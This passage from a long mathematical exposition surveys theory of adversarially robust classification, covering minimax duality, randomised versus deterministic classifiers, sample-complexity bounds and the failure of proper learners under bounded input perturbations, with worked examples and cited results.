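The proof depends on two properties of $\mathcal A_\varepsilon(D)$. It is convex, since a mixture of two reachable distributions is reachable. It is also compact, so every sequence of reachable distributions has a subsequence that converges to a reachable one. No mass can escape to infinity when none may travel farther than ε, and the limit on distance still holds after convergence. With these two properties the equality is a case of Fan's minimax theorem, an extension of von Neumann's. It also has a short direct proof:

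1. Take any number $c$ above the right-hand side. For every $Q$, some classifier has a loss below $c$. By upper semicontinuity, the same classifier has a loss below $c$ on all distributions close to $Q$.
2. By compactness, finitely many of these classifiers, $f_1,\dots,f_m$, are enough. On every $Q$, at least one of them has a loss below $c$.
3. For each $Q$, plot the point $(L(f_1,Q),\dots,L(f_m,Q))$. Because the loss is linear in $Q$, these points form a convex set, and none of them has all its coordinates at $c$ or above.
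4. A hyperplane therefore separates the set from the region where all coordinates are at least $c$. Its coefficients, scaled to add up to 1, are probabilities $p_i$ with $\sum_i p_iL(f_i,Q)\le c$ for every $Q$.

The mixture with these probabilities loses at most $c$ against any attack. Since $c$ can be as close to the right-hand side as we like, finite mixtures can come within any tolerance of the value, but the argument gives no useful limit on how many classifiers they need.

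An optimal attack always exists, but the learner may have no optimal mixture of classifiers. Suppose half the data are at 0 with label −1, the other half are uniform between 2 and 3 with label +1, and the attacker's radius is 1. The learner predicts +1 to the right of a cut-off between 1 and 2, and any input exactly on the cut-off counts as an error. With the cut-off at $1+s$ for $s>0$, the attacker succeeds only on the inputs between 2 and $2+s$, so the robust risk is $s/2$. At $s=0$ the attacker can move every negative input onto the cut-off, and the risk jumps to 1/2. The learner can therefore bring the risk arbitrarily close to 0, but no cut-off or mixture of cut-offs makes it exactly 0.

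Meunier and colleagues rule this out by requiring the set of weights to be compact and the loss to be lower semicontinuous in the weights, so that the loss cannot jump up in the limit as it does here. A continuous loss with weights confined to a closed, bounded set satisfies this condition. The 0-1 loss generally doesn't, unless the learner has only finitely many classifiers. Without the condition, an approximate equilibrium still exists to within any tolerance.

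### When the classifier may be any function

Suppose two equally likely classes on a line follow normal distributions with means −1 and +1 and standard deviation 1, and the attacker can move each input by up to 1/2. A classifier with its cut-off at 0 fails on an input from the negative class if it lies above −1/2, which has probability 30.9%, and the same holds for the positive class by symmetry. If the attacker instead commits first and shifts every input by 1/2 towards the other class, the means become −1/2 and +1/2, and the best classifier for the shifted classes also errs on 30.9% of inputs. The cut-off at 0 and this shift are therefore an equilibrium in which neither player randomises. Without an attacker, the error would be 15.9%.

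Pydi and Jog (2019), in *Adversarial risk via optimal transport and optimal couplings*, showed that an optimal transport cost between the two classes determines the lowest robust risk in general. For equally likely classes with distributions $p_0$ and $p_1$,

$$\min_f R(f)=\tfrac12\big(1-D_\varepsilon(p_0,p_1)\big).$$

Here $D_\varepsilon$ is the smallest share of mass left unmatched when we pair points from the two classes that are at most 2ε apart. One direction holds because the attacker can move both members of a matched pair to their midpoint, where the classifier must err on one of them. The other direction uses a duality theorem by Volker Strassen. In the example with normal distributions, the attacker can match 61.7% of the mass, so no architecture or amount of data can bring the error under attack below half of that, 30.9%.

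The full equilibrium result is in Pydi and Jog (2022), *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk*. For inputs in $\mathbb R^d$, any two class distributions and any class proportions, there are an optimal attack and an optimal decision region, again without randomisation. Write $A^\varepsilon$ for the set of points within ε of a region $A$. The proof rests on the inequality

$$p\big((A\cup B)^\varepsilon\big)+p\big((A\cap B)^\varepsilon\big)\le p(A^\varepsilon)+p(B^\varepsilon),$$

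which holds because a point near $A\cap B$ is near both regions. Peter Huber and Strassen had used inequalities of this form in 1973 to find worst-case distributions for statistical tests. Pydi and Jog also had to repair the definition of robust risk. Even for a well-behaved (Borel) region $A$, the set $A^\varepsilon$ can fall outside the Borel sets, and then its probability may be undefined unless one admits more sets as measurable.

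Randomising doesn't help the learner here. Let $g(x)$ be the probability that a randomised classifier answers +1 at $x$. The learner can implement this classifier by drawing a threshold $t$ uniformly between 0 and 1 and answering +1 wherever $g(x)>t$. For a negative input, the attacker's best choice against every threshold is the point in the perturbation set with the largest $g$, so knowing $t$ wouldn't help the attacker. The robust risk of the randomised classifier therefore equals the average robust risk of the thresholded ones, and at least one threshold does as well as the mixture. This argument fails for an attacker who must choose one of $k$ distributions for all inputs, because the worst distribution can change with the threshold.

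The argument works only for two classes. It fails for three equally likely classes at the corners of a triangle with sides of length 2 when the attacker's radius is 1. The attacker can move any two classes to the midpoint of the side between them, but cannot move all three to the same point. A deterministic classifier gives each midpoint one label, so it can protect only one class, and its robust risk is 2/3. A classifier that tosses a coin between the two possible classes at each midpoint has a robust risk of 1/2. An attacker who commits first can also guarantee a risk of 1/2 by sending half of each class to each of its two midpoints. So with three classes, deterministic classifiers can have a duality gap even when the learner may use any function.

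### Why networks of a fixed size can need randomness

With two labels, the threshold argument turns a mixture of networks into a vote that outputs +1 when at least a certain share of the networks do. A vote among ten networks is usually not a network of the original size, so a learner that must stay within its class may have no single classifier as good as the mixture. In the three-point example from the opening section, the vote that outputs the outer points' label only when both classifiers do is a constant classifier. Its robust risk is 1/2, lower than the fair mixture's 3/4, but it is not in the class.

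Meunier and colleagues proved that the duality gap is zero even without randomising when the set of weights is convex and the loss is convex in the weights. The learner can then average the weights instead of drawing a classifier at random, and by convexity the averaged classifier has no higher loss than the mixture. Linear classifiers with a convex loss are the standard example. The loss of a deep network is not convex in its weights, so averaging the weights of two good networks can produce a bad one.

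In 2021, Meunier and colleagues also trained mixtures of up to four networks for CIFAR-10, using the standard ResNet-18 design. The mixtures beat a single adversarially trained network by more than one percentage point of accuracy under attack. Training two networks took about four times as long as standard adversarial training, and training four took about twelve times as long. The team kept the better of two runs for each setup and warned against drawing precise conclusions. A small gain is compatible with the theorem because the theorem concerns the best mixture in the class and gives no method for finding it with neural networks.

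### An attacker who pays for each move

Rafael Pinot and colleagues argued in *Randomization Matters* (2020) that randomised classifiers are more robust than deterministic ones and that the game has no equilibrium in deterministic strategies. This seems to contradict Pydi and Jog's theorem, but Pydi and Jog reply that the two results are about different attackers. Pinot and colleagues' attacker has no strict limit on each input. Instead, the game subtracts a penalty from the damage the attacker does.

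A small example shows why the penalty matters. Suppose a positive and a negative input are equally likely, and the attacker can move each to the same point between them. Suppose first that there is no penalty for moving. If the learner gives the middle point a fixed label, the attacker succeeds on one of the two inputs, so the risk is 1/2. If the learner labels that point by a fair coin toss, the attacker moves both inputs and succeeds half the time on each, so the risk is again 1/2.

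Now suppose the attacker incurs a penalty of 0.6 for each move, where an error counts as 1. Against a fixed label, the attacker moves one input and gains 0.4 on it, or 0.2 on average over the two inputs. Against the coin toss, a move would gain it $0.5-0.6=-0.1$, so it stays put, and randomising lowers the learner's loss from 0.2 to 0. The case for random classifiers with two classes therefore depends on the kind of attacker, unless the set of classifiers available to the learner is itself restricted.

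### Losses that training can minimise

Minimising the 0-1 loss is computationally intractable in general, so practical training uses a surrogate, such as the exponential loss $e^{-yf(x)}$, where the sign of the score $f(x)$ gives the predicted label. Frank and Niles-Weed (2022) proved in *Existence and Minimax Theorems for Adversarial Surrogate Risks in Binary Classification* that the duality gap is also zero for such losses when the learner may use any Borel function. The loss must be non-negative, lower semicontinuous and non-increasing in $yf(x)$, and it must tend to 0 as $yf(x)$ grows. It need not be convex, and the classes need not have densities. An optimal attack and an optimal score function both exist, provided scores may be infinite. Infinite scores are needed because, for example, the exponential loss has no finite minimiser at inputs where only one label can occur.

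The proof replaces the losses of the two classes, $\phi(f)$ and $\phi(-f)$, with two separate functions $h_1$ and $h_0$. At every input, these functions must satisfy linear inequalities that any actual pair of losses satisfies. This makes the problem convex, and the Fenchel-Rockafellar duality theorem gives the equality. The last step shows that choosing $h_1$ and $h_0$ separately doesn't lower the minimum.

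Every optimal attack in this game is optimal against every optimal classifier, and some attack is optimal for all such losses at once. Frank and Niles-Weed suggest this may explain why adversarial examples transfer between networks, since the worst attack depends on the data, not on a particular model. The explanation fits networks that are close to optimal under attack. But when researchers first observed transfer in 2013, it was between networks trained without an attacker. Those networks are far from optimal in this game, so the theorem does not directly cover that result.

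An equilibrium for the surrogate also doesn't guarantee a low robust risk. Meunier and colleagues cite earlier proofs that no convex loss is a good substitute for the 0-1 loss under attack. For example, suppose all the data is at 0, both labels are equally likely, and the attacker can move each input by up to 1. A classifier gives every point to the right of 0 a score of $s > 0$ and every other point a score of $-s$. As $s$ shrinks to 0, the exponential loss under attack, $e^s$, approaches its minimum of 1. But the attacker can always move the input to a point where the score has the wrong sign, so the robust risk stays at 1, while a constant classifier has a robust risk of 1/2.

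A non-convex ramp loss, which falls in a straight line from 1 at a score of zero to 0 at a small positive margin, avoids this problem. *The Adversarial Consistency of Surrogate Risks for Binary Classification* (2023) uses such a loss to give another proof that the duality gap is zero for the 0-1 loss. The ramp is never below the 0-1 loss, but the lowest loss a classifier can achieve against a fixed attack is the same for both. The two games therefore have the same value, and a classifier that is optimal for the ramp is also optimal for the 0-1 loss.

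### Estimating the value from a sample

The game has value $V(D)$ on the true distribution and $V(D_n)$ on $n$ examples. If the learner may use any function, $V(D_n)$ can vary little between samples and still be far from $V(D)$. Replacing one example changes the average 0-1 loss of any classifier by at most $1/n$, so the standard deviation of $V(D_n)$ is at most $1/(2\sqrt n)$, or 1.6 percentage points for 1,000 examples.

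Now suppose each input has ten features, each uniform between 0 and 1, and a coin toss decides every label. The true value is 1/2 whatever the attacker does. If the attacker can change each feature by at most 0.05, it can move two inputs to the same point only when they differ by at most 0.1 in every feature. The probability that two random inputs are this close is about 6 in 100 million. A sample of 1,000 contains at most 250,000 pairs with opposite labels, so the probability that the attacker can't merge any of them is above 98%. In that case, some classifier has an empirical robust risk of 0, and the value of the sample game is 0 instead of 1/2.

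Kim and Kwon (2026), in *Statistical Inference for Adversarial Training*, analyse both the fluctuation and the bias. They let the learner randomise and replace the strict limit with a smooth, strictly convex penalty, such as $(d(x,x')/\varepsilon)^q$ with $q>1$, subtracted from the attacker's gain. As $q$ grows, this penalty tends to zero for moves shorter than ε and to infinity for longer ones, so the strict limit is nearly a limiting case. The strict limit itself is too unstable for their proofs. In one of their examples, three equally likely classes occupy single points that the attacker can just bring together, so the value is 2/3. If one of the points moves outward even slightly, the attacker can no longer reach the others from it, and the value drops to 1/3.

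For the smooth cost, their first central limit theorem is

$$\sqrt n\,\big(V(D_n)-\mathbb E\,V(D_n)\big)\to\mathcal N\big(0,\operatorname{Var}g(x,y)\big).$$

The function $g$ is an optimal solution of the dual problem, and $g(x)$ is roughly how much the example $x$ contributes to the game's value. This solution needs to be unique, because another one could give a different variance. Kim and Kwon prove uniqueness for two classes whose distributions have densities and connected supports, except when the optimal attack can pair off the classes completely.

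The theorem is centred on the expected sample value, not on $V(D)$. An interval built from it therefore describes how much the estimate varies between samples, but it could miss the true value entirely. The bias makes the sample game look easier on average than the real one, because a classifier fitted to the sample does at least as well on that sample as the best classifier for the whole population.

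Their second theorem is centred on a population value, but it requires adding random noise to the inputs. The noise must have a sufficiently smooth density, as Gaussian noise does. The limit is again normal, with fluctuations of order $1/\sqrt n$. However, the estimate now concerns the game on noisy data, whose value may differ from that of the original game. The theorem also doesn't specify how large $n$ must be before the normal approximation is good, which could matter a lot in high dimension.

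### What the dimension costs

Kim and Kwon also bound the excess robust risk, meaning how far the classifier that is optimal on the sample falls short of the best one. They call this the generalization error, but it is not the robust generalization gap. Risk here includes the attacker's cost. Let $W_1(D,D_n)$ be the smallest average distance over which one must move the mass of $D$ to obtain $D_n$, counting a change of label as a distance of 1. Then

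$$\text{excess robust risk}\le 2\max(2,L_c)\,W_1(D,D_n),$$

where $L_c$ depends on the cost. The bound holds because the attacker smooths the loss. The classifier may jump at a boundary, but the attacker's best net gain changes only gradually as the starting point moves. The attacker never pays more than 1, so with the cost $(d/\varepsilon)^q$ it never moves farther than ε, and the slope of the cost there is $q/\varepsilon$. The worst-case loss can therefore change no faster than $q/\varepsilon$ per unit of distance. Moving the data from $D$ to $D_n$ then changes each classifier's risk by at most a constant times $W_1$. The factor of 2 appears because the comparison involves both the fitted classifier and the best one. A cost that closely imitates the strict limit has a large $q$, and the bound becomes correspondingly weak.

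If the inputs have a finite third moment, the expected excess risk is at most of order $n^{-1/2}$ in one dimension, $n^{-1/2}\sqrt{\log n}$ in two, and $n^{-1/d}$ in three or more. For $d=10$:

| Examples | $n^{-1/10}$ | $n^{-1/2}$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.50 | 0.03 |
| 1 million | 0.25 | 0.001 |
| 1 billion | 0.13 | 0.00003 |

In ten dimensions, halving the bound takes $2^{10}=1{,}024$ times as much data, compared with four times at the usual rate. The published constant factor is also large, at least 400 when the inputs have a typical size of 1 (measured by the cube root of the third moment). The bound is informative only once it falls below 1, which then takes about $10^{26}$ examples.

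Kim and Kwon give a second bound for data that occupy a much smaller part of the input space, as data often do. For bounded data, any exponent $k$ greater than both 2 and the data's own dimension can replace $d$. If ten-dimensional inputs lie on a smooth three-dimensional surface, halving the bound takes only a little more than eight times the data. However, the explicit constant is then roughly a million for data of diameter 1.

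Both bounds are upper limits, so the learner may do better on a particular problem. They are slow because the learner can use any measurable function, and the only smoothness they rely on is what the attacker provides. If the learner restricts the class of functions in advance, the sample complexity can depend on that class instead of the input dimension.

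## Classifier classes of finite VC dimension

Ordinary learning needs about $d/\varepsilon^2$ examples for a class of VC dimension $d$, and the learner only has to pick the classifier with the fewest training errors. The same method can fail completely against an attacker who alters each input separately, even when $d=1$.

Whether minimising the empirical robust risk fails depends on the adversarial VC dimension. For each labelled example, the worst-case loss is 1 if some allowed perturbation fools the classifier and 0 otherwise. The adversarial VC dimension is the largest number of labelled examples on which these losses can form every pattern of zeros and ones as the classifier ranges over the class. If the dimension is finite, a sample of the usual size for that dimension makes the empirical robust risk accurate for the whole class at once, so minimising it works. The adversarial VC dimension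 can be close to $d$, moderately larger or infinite.

### At most k corruptions per input

*Learning and inference in the presence of corrupted inputs* (Feige, Mansour and Schapire, 2015) studies an attacker who can corrupt each input in at most $k$ ways. In their example, a classifier decides which employees deserve a bonus, and a manager can round the reported hours up or down before the classifier sees them. The learner commits to a mixture of classifiers. The attacker then sees the true input and replaces it with a corrupted version.

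This attacker is much stronger than one who picks one of $k$ distributions, because it chooses after seeing the input. Its choices could be described in advance by a rule that assigns a corruption to every input, but there are far more than $k$ such rules. With two possible corruptions for each of 20 inputs, there are already $2^{20}$ rules, about a million, so the bounds for finitely many distributions are of no use here.

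Feige and colleagues solve the game on the training sample by repeated play, as in the case of $k$ distributions. The attacker now in effect runs a separate copy of Hedge for each training example, with weights over that example's $k$ corruptions. The learner needs only a program that minimises ordinary training error, which it calls once per round on the weighted corrupted examples. Its mixture is again the plain average of the classifiers from all rounds.

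Applying the earlier Hedge bound to each example separately shows that $4\ln(k)/\varepsilon^2$ rounds are enough to bring the mixture's average worst-case loss on the sample within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible. For $k=50$ and $\varepsilon=0.05$, that is about 6,260 rounds. The paper's theorem requires more rounds than this, by a factor equal to the sample size.

To carry the result over to new data, Feige and colleagues approximate any mixture by an average of roughly $1/\varepsilon^2$ classifiers drawn from it. A finite class $\mathcal F$ has about $|\mathcal F|^{1/\varepsilon^2}$ such averages, and a union bound over all of them gives a sample size of order

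$$\frac{1}{\varepsilon^4}\log\frac{|\mathcal F|}{\delta}.$$

Attias, Kontorovich and Mansour (2022), in *Improved Generalization Bounds for Adversarially Robust Learning*, extended the guarantee to infinite classes and improved the dependence on ε. The journal version of their bound is

$$O\!\left(\frac{1}{\varepsilon^2}\Big(kd\,\log^{3/2+\alpha}(kd)+\log\frac1\delta\Big)\right)\quad\text{for any }\alpha>0,$$

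so the final dependence on $k$ is linear, up to logarithms. For a finite class this replaces a factor of $1/\varepsilon^2$ with a factor of $k$. Leaving logarithms aside, it is an improvement at $\varepsilon=0.05$ only if there are fewer than 400 corruptions per input.

The factor $k$ comes from the maximum over corruptions. If none of $k$ losses changes by more than some amount, their maximum doesn't either. Because of this property, a contraction inequality for Rademacher complexity bounds the complexity of the maximum, but it introduces a factor of $\sqrt k$ and some logarithms. Ignoring the logarithms, the complexity term is of order $\sqrt{kd/n}$, and making it smaller than $\varepsilon$ requires $n$ to be about $kd/\varepsilon^2$.

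This analysis covers mixtures, whose losses can take any value between 0 and 1. A learner that outputs a single classifier from the class needs far fewer examples, as a short count shows. A sample of $n$ examples has at most $nk$ corrupted versions. By Sauer's lemma, a class of VC dimension $d$ can label $nk$ points in at most $(enk/d)^d$ ways, and each labelling determines all $n$ worst-case losses. All $2^n$ patterns of losses can therefore occur only if

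$$2^n\le\Big(\frac{enk}{d}\Big)^d,$$

which limits $n$ to order $d\log k$. For $d=100$ and $k=50$ the adversarial VC dimension is at most 1,047, compared with $kd=5{,}000$. Minimising the empirical robust risk then needs about $d\log(k)/\varepsilon^2$ examples.

Even for mixtures, the sample size need not grow linearly with $k$. An average of about $\log(k/\varepsilon)/\varepsilon^2$ classifiers is accurate on all $k$ corruptions of a typical input, and repeating the counting argument for such averages gives a sample size of order $d/\varepsilon^4$, in which $k$ appears only in logarithms.

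### A class of VC dimension 1 that defeats every proper learner

The logarithm is small for 50 corruptions, but a ball around an image contains infinitely many perturbations. A proper learner always outputs a classifier from the class it was given, while an improper learner may output any classifier, such as a vote among several members of the class. *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly* (Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro, 2019) shows that proper learners may fail under attack even when the VC dimension is finite, although a finite VC dimension is enough for them to succeed in ordinary learning.

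The construction starts with $m$ inputs $x_1,\dots,x_m$ whose perturbation sets don't overlap. For every string $b$ of $m$ bits, it defines a classifier $h_b$ that outputs −1 at exactly one point in the perturbation set of each $x_i$ with $b_i=1$, and +1 everywhere else. No two classifiers output −1 at the same point, and none outputs −1 at any of the original inputs.

The class has VC dimension 1, because no two points can receive all four combinations of labels. If both points are exceptional for the same classifier, every classifier gives them the same label. If they are exceptional for different classifiers, no classifier labels both −1. A point that is exceptional for no classifier always gets +1.

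If every $x_i$ has the label +1, all $2^m$ classifiers classify every $x_i$ correctly when there is no attacker. With an attacker, $h_b$ fails on exactly the inputs $x_i$ with $b_i=1$, so every pattern of worst-case losses occurs and the adversarial VC dimension is at least $m$. Each perturbation set contains $2^{m-1}$ exceptional points, so $m$ is about $\log_2 k$ if $k$ counts only those points. The $d\log k$ bound is therefore close to tight for this class.

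To defeat a learner that sees $m$ examples, Montasser and colleagues use $3m$ inputs and keep only the classifiers that are vulnerable on exactly $m$ of them. The data are uniform over $2m$ of the inputs, but the learner doesn't know which ones. One classifier in the class is perfect because the $m$ inputs on which it is vulnerable never occur.

Suppose the learner has seen $m$ different inputs. It can pick a classifier that is robust on all of them, which gives an empirical robust risk of 0. But every classifier it can pick is vulnerable on $m$ inputs, so for this one they are all among the $2m$ inputs the learner hasn't seen. Half of those unseen inputs belong to the data, and the learner can't tell from the sample which half. On average, $m/2$ of the vulnerable inputs are therefore among the $2m$ inputs in the data, and the expected robust risk is 1/4. Picking a classifier that is vulnerable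 on an input already seen raises the expected risk, and repeated examples give the learner less information. So for some choice of the $2m$ inputs in the data, the robust risk exceeds 1/8 with probability at least 1/7.

A larger sample would solve the problem for any given $m$. Montasser and colleagues therefore combine the constructions for all $m$ into one class, still of VC dimension 1, in which each classifier is wrong on the inputs that belong to other values of $m$. For every sample size, the learner then fails on some distribution, even though the class contains a perfect classifier for that distribution.

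The attacker here is exact and the optimisation is perfect, so the failure comes entirely from the robust generalization gap in the opening section's inequality. A real attacker would add an attack gap, because gradient search has practically no chance of finding an isolated exceptional point, the kind of input that Mądry and colleagues could not rule out. The measured training loss would therefore be 0 for every classifier in $h_b$'s family.

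An improper learner can succeed on these distributions by returning the majority vote of any three different classifiers built for the same $m$. No two of them share an exceptional point, so at most one is wrong at any perturbation, and the vote is right everywhere. The vote isn't in the class, so no proper learner can return it.

### Learning by vote

Montasser and colleagues proved that voting works for every class of finite VC dimension and any perturbation sets. We first assume that some classifier in the class has a robust risk of 0. Given $n$ training examples, the learner proceeds as follows.

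1. **Build a pool of classifiers.** Choose a subset size $s$, of order $d$, that is large enough for ordinary learning to an error of 1/3. For every subset of $s$ training examples, find a classifier in the class that makes no error on any perturbation of those examples. The pool has at most $(en/s)^s$ members.
2. **Inflate the sample.** Replace each training example with all of its perturbations, keeping the label. The result is usually infinite.
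3. **Make it finite again.** Two perturbations are interchangeable if the same members of the pool get them right. Keep one from each group.
4. **Find a weak classifier for any weighting.** Put any weights on the remaining points. By the choice of $s$, some $s$ of these points have the property that every classifier in the class that gets them right has a weighted error below 1/3. Each point is a perturbation of some training example, and the pool contains a classifier that is robust on all the examples involved. That classifier gets the $s$ points right, so its weighted error is below 1/3.
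5. **Boost.** Repeatedly pick such a classifier and raise the relative weight of the points it gets wrong. After a number of rounds proportional to the logarithm of the number of points, at least 5/9 of the chosen classifiers are right at every point. Their majority vote therefore makes no error on any perturbation of any training example.
6. **Thin the vote.** Keep a small selection of the chosen classifiers that still has a majority for the right label at every point.

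The number of points left after the third step and the number of voters needed in the last step depend on the dual VC dimension $d^*$. This dimension swaps the roles of inputs and classifiers, so $d^*$ is the largest number of classifiers whose answers can form every possible combination as the input varies. About $d^*$ voters are enough. Each voter is determined by the $s$ examples used to fit it, so the final vote depends on only about $d\,d^*$ training examples.

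This property, called sample compression, is what guarantees good performance on new data. Suppose a classifier can be reconstructed from $\kappa$ of the $n$ examples and makes no robust error on the sample. Fix which $\kappa$ examples to use. The other $n-\kappa$ then act as a fresh test set, and a classifier with a robust risk above ε passes such a test with probability at most $(1-\varepsilon)^{n-\kappa}$. There are at most $n^\kappa$ ways to choose the examples in order, so with probability at least $1-\delta$,

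$$R(\hat f)\le\frac{\kappa\ln n+\ln(1/\delta)}{n-\kappa}.$$

With $\kappa=100$, $n=100{,}000$ and $\delta=5\%$, the robust risk is at most 1.2%. The argument does not require the empirical robust risk to be accurate for every classifier in the class, so the bound holds even when the adversarial VC dimension is infinite.

Solving for the sample size gives

$$O\!\left(\frac{d\,d^*}{\varepsilon}\log\frac{d\,d^*}{\varepsilon}+\frac1\varepsilon\log\frac1\delta\right).$$

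Patrice Assouad proved in 1983 that $d^*$ is less than $2^{d+1}$, so the bound is at worst exponential in $d$. For $d=10$, the product $d\,d^*$ could be as large as 20,470, while ordinary learning depends on $d$ alone. For many natural classes, $d^*$ is much smaller. For linear classifiers, it is of order $d$, so the product is of order $d^2$.

If every classifier in the class makes some robust error, the learner first finds the largest part of the sample on which some classifier makes none, and boosts on that part. The sample size then grows as $d\,d^*/\varepsilon^2$, up to logarithmic factors.

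The method is impractical as an algorithm. It fits a classifier to each of about $n^d$ subsets, or roughly $10^{30}$ before simplification for 1,000 examples and $d=10$, and the boosting step needs even more time and memory. Montasser and colleagues present it as a proof that learning is possible and suggest that practical work should look at ensembles and other improper methods.

### What this means for adversarial training

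Adversarial training is a proper learner, because it returns a network with the architecture the developer chose. A finite VC dimension therefore doesn't guarantee that the training will work, even if the attacker is exact and the optimiser finds the global minimum. Any guarantee must use another property of the networks, such as a bound on their adversarial VC dimension or on the size of their weights.

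The bad class was constructed only for the proof, and its classifiers differ at isolated points that no ordinary architecture would single out, so the theorem doesn't show that adversarial training fails for real networks. In 2019 Montasser and colleagues left open whether proper and improper learners differ much for any particular class of neural networks. The gap of about 20 points between training and test accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 is compatible with such a difference, but could have other causes, including too little data for any learner.

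Adversarial training has a second limitation, which voting doesn't remove. In *Adversarially Robust Learning* (2022), Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro defined a local learner as one that knows the perturbation sets of the training inputs but not those of other inputs. Adversarial training is local, and so is their 2019 voting method. They proved that local learners can fail at tasks that are trivial for a learner that knows all the perturbation sets.

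Their example has infinitely many triples of points: a positive input, a negative input and a point between them. Every classifier in the class labels the first two correctly, and the class allows any labels on the middle points. In each triple, a coin toss decides whether the middle point is a perturbation of the positive or of the negative input. A learner that knows the results of all the coin tosses needs no training examples, because it can give each middle point the label of the input it was perturbed from.

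A local learner finds out the results only for triples in its sample. If the data are uniform over $3m$ triples and the learner sees $m$ examples, at least two thirds of the triples are missing from the sample. For each of these, the learner has to guess the middle label, and a wrong guess makes one of the two inputs vulnerable. The expected robust risk is therefore at least $\tfrac23\cdot\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac12=\tfrac16$ for any $m$.

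In image classification, the perturbation set usually has the same shape around every image, so a developer knows it for every image. Adversarial training doesn't use this knowledge when it classifies a new image, but randomised smoothing does, by classifying many noisy copies of the image and taking a vote. Montasser and colleagues give randomised smoothing as a practical example of a method that isn't local.

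### The optimal learner and its unknown rate

The 2022 paper also constructs a learner that is close to optimal for every class and every choice of perturbation sets. The learner works by resolving every possible ambiguity in advance.

We can define a graph whose vertices are all the datasets of $n$ labelled examples that some classifier in the class gets right under every perturbation. An edge joins two datasets if they share $n-1$ examples and the two remaining examples have opposite labels but a perturbation $z$ in common. A learner that has seen the $n-1$ shared examples and then receives $z$ can't tell which of the two inputs it came from, so it can't tell which label is correct.

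Pointing the edge towards one of the datasets means that the learner predicts that dataset's label for the ambiguous input, so directing every edge gives the learner a rule for every such input. In a given dataset, the examples with at least one edge pointing away from the dataset are those on which the learner could fail if it trained on the other $n-1$ and the attacker altered the one left out. If no dataset has more than $a$ such examples, the expected robust risk after $n-1$ training examples is at most $a/n$, because the examples are drawn independently from the same distribution and each is equally likely to be the new one.

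The optimal learner chooses the directions that make the largest count as small as possible. With $2n-1$ examples, its worst-case expected robust risk is at most four times the lowest that any learner can guarantee with $n$ examples. The proof shows that directing the edges according to any good learner's predictions produces a low count. The result assumes that the class contains a perfect classifier for the data, and the optimal learner isn't practical because the graph is usually infinite.

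The same graph yields a dimension, $D$, that plays the role of the VC dimension. It is the largest $n$ for which some finite part of the graph leaves, however one directs its edges, a dataset with a count of at least $n/3$. A class is robustly learnable exactly when $D$ is finite, and the number of examples needed for a constant confidence level lies between orders

$$\frac{D}{\varepsilon}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{D}{\varepsilon}\log^2\frac{D}{\varepsilon}.$$

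The VC dimension can't play this role, because it can be infinite when learning is easy. Suppose the class contains every function and the attacker can turn any input into any other. Only constant classifiers can then be robust, and one example shows which constant to choose. In a less extreme case, the inputs have infinitely many features and the attacker can change all but 20 of them at will. The class of all linear classifiers through the origin has infinite VC dimension, but the learner can ignore the corruptible features and learn from about 20/ε examples, up to logarithmic factors.

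For classes of finite VC dimension, it is an open question how large $D$ can be. The best general bound in the 2022 paper is the smaller of $d\,d^*$ and the adversarial VC dimension, up to logarithms. Since $d^*$ can be exponential in $d$, this bound leaves open whether $D$ grows linearly in $d$, exponentially, or somewhere in between. Montasser and colleagues conjectured but did not prove that $D$ is at most a constant times $d$. If they are right, robust learning never needs many more examples than ordinary learning, provided the learner may be improper and knows the perturbation sets everywhere.

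### Halfspaces and small networks

Some classes have a small adversarial VC dimension, so minimising the empirical robust risk works for them. The best case is halfspaces, which classify an input $x$ by the sign of $w\cdot x+b$. With $p$ input features, their VC dimension is $p+1$. Cullina, Bhagoji and Mittal proved in 2018 that the adversarial VC dimension of halfspaces is also $p+1$ when the attacker can move each input by up to a fixed distance in an $\ell_q$ norm, such as the Euclidean distance ($q=2$) or the largest change to any feature ($q=\infty$).

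The proof is short because the worst attack on a linear score has a formula. An attacker with radius $r$ can lower $y(w\cdot x+b)$ by exactly $r\|w\|_*$, where $\|\cdot\|_*$ is the dual norm, for example the sum of absolute weights if the attacker may change each feature by $r$. If a score of zero counts as an error, the attack therefore succeeds when

$$y(w\cdot x+b)\le r\|w\|_*.$$

Take any $p+2$ labelled inputs. The vectors $y_i(x_i,1)$ have $p+1$ coordinates, so some combination of them with coefficients $a_i$, not all zero, equals zero. We may assume that the coefficients have a sum of at least 0, since otherwise we can reverse all their signs. Suppose the attack failed on every input with $a_i>0$ and succeeded on all the others. Then

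$$\sum_i a_i\,y_i(w\cdot x_i+b)>r\|w\|_*\sum_i a_i\ge0,$$

but the left side is zero. This pattern of losses is therefore impossible for every $w$ and $b$, and the adversarial VC dimension is at most $p+1$. Widely spaced inputs show that it is also at least $p+1$. The sample size for halfspaces is thus of the same order with and without the attacker, although the lowest achievable error may be much higher with one. Bounds that depend on the norm of the weights instead of $p$ need the same formula.

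A network with sign activations combines several halfspaces. Each hidden unit outputs +1 or −1 depending on which side of a hyperplane the input is on, and later layers combine these outputs. Knowing whether an attacker can flip each unit on its own doesn't settle whether the network is robust, because the attacker moves one input that all units share. For example, suppose an input at 0 on a line has the label −1, the attacker has radius 1, and the network outputs −1 if at least one of its two units does. If the first unit outputs −1 up to and including 0 and the second outputs −1 from 0 on, the attacker can flip either unit but never both at once, so the network is robust. If the second unit outputs −1 only from 0.5 on, the attacker can still flip each unit on its own, but can also move the input to 0.25, where the network outputs +1.

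The adversarial VC dimension is still finite. Suppose the network has $p$ features and $q$ hidden units, and the attacker can change each feature by at most $r$, so the perturbation set is a box. A given combination of hidden outputs occurs inside the box exactly when a system of linear inequalities has a solution. The signs of finitely many determinants, each a polynomial in the hidden weights, determine whether a solution exists. Warren's theorem limits how many sign patterns these polynomials can produce as the weights vary. A single output unit can combine $q$ signs in at most $2^{q^2}$ ways. Together, these two bounds give an adversarial VC dimension of order $pq(p+q)$, up to logarithms.

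For ten features and ten hidden units, the explicit bound is below 4,500. A classical bound for the same network without an attacker is about 1,200. Further layers of sign units add only the number of ways they can combine the hidden outputs.

A similar argument shows that any fixed ReLU architecture has a finite adversarial VC dimension against such a box. Adversarial training with an exact attacker and perfect optimisation would therefore succeed on a large enough sample, unlike in the 2019 construction. But bounds from counting weights are far too large to be useful for modern networks. The output of a sign network is also flat almost everywhere, so neither the attacker nor the learner can use gradients to choose a direction.

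### Ignoring a small share of perturbations

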